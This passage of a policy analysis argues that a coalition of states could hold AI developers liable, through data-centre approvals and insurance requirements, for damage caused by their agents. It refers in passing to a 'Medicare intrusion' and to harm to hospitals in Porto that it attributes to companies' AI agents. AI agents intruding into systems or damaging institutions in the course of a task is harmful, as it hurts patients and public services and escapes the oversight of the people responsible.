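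A small group of states could start without waiting for that. The Paris Convention began among Western European governments, and most of its parties are still from that region. Johanna Weaver, a former chief cyber negotiator for Australia at the UN, told TimesLIVE that Australia's record of regulating technology despite American resistance puts it in a position to lead other countries in a campaign for better AI guardrails. She was talking about safety rules and saw the American response as an open question.

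A group of states without the United States or China could not make either government pay, but it could make their companies pay, and it has some means of persuading those companies. When the Medicare intrusion became public, OpenAI and Anthropic had partnerships with data centres that would be among Australia's largest and were still awaiting government clearance. Experts told TimesLIVE that planning authorities might now give more weight to whether a company benefits the community. The authorities or the government could also ask for insurance that covers damage by the company's agents anywhere in the country, much as ports bargained over the *Savannah*.

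If several countries asked for the same terms, a developer would find it harder to get better terms from one by threatening to go to another, and the hospitals in Porto could claim from an insurer if the developer did business in Portugal.
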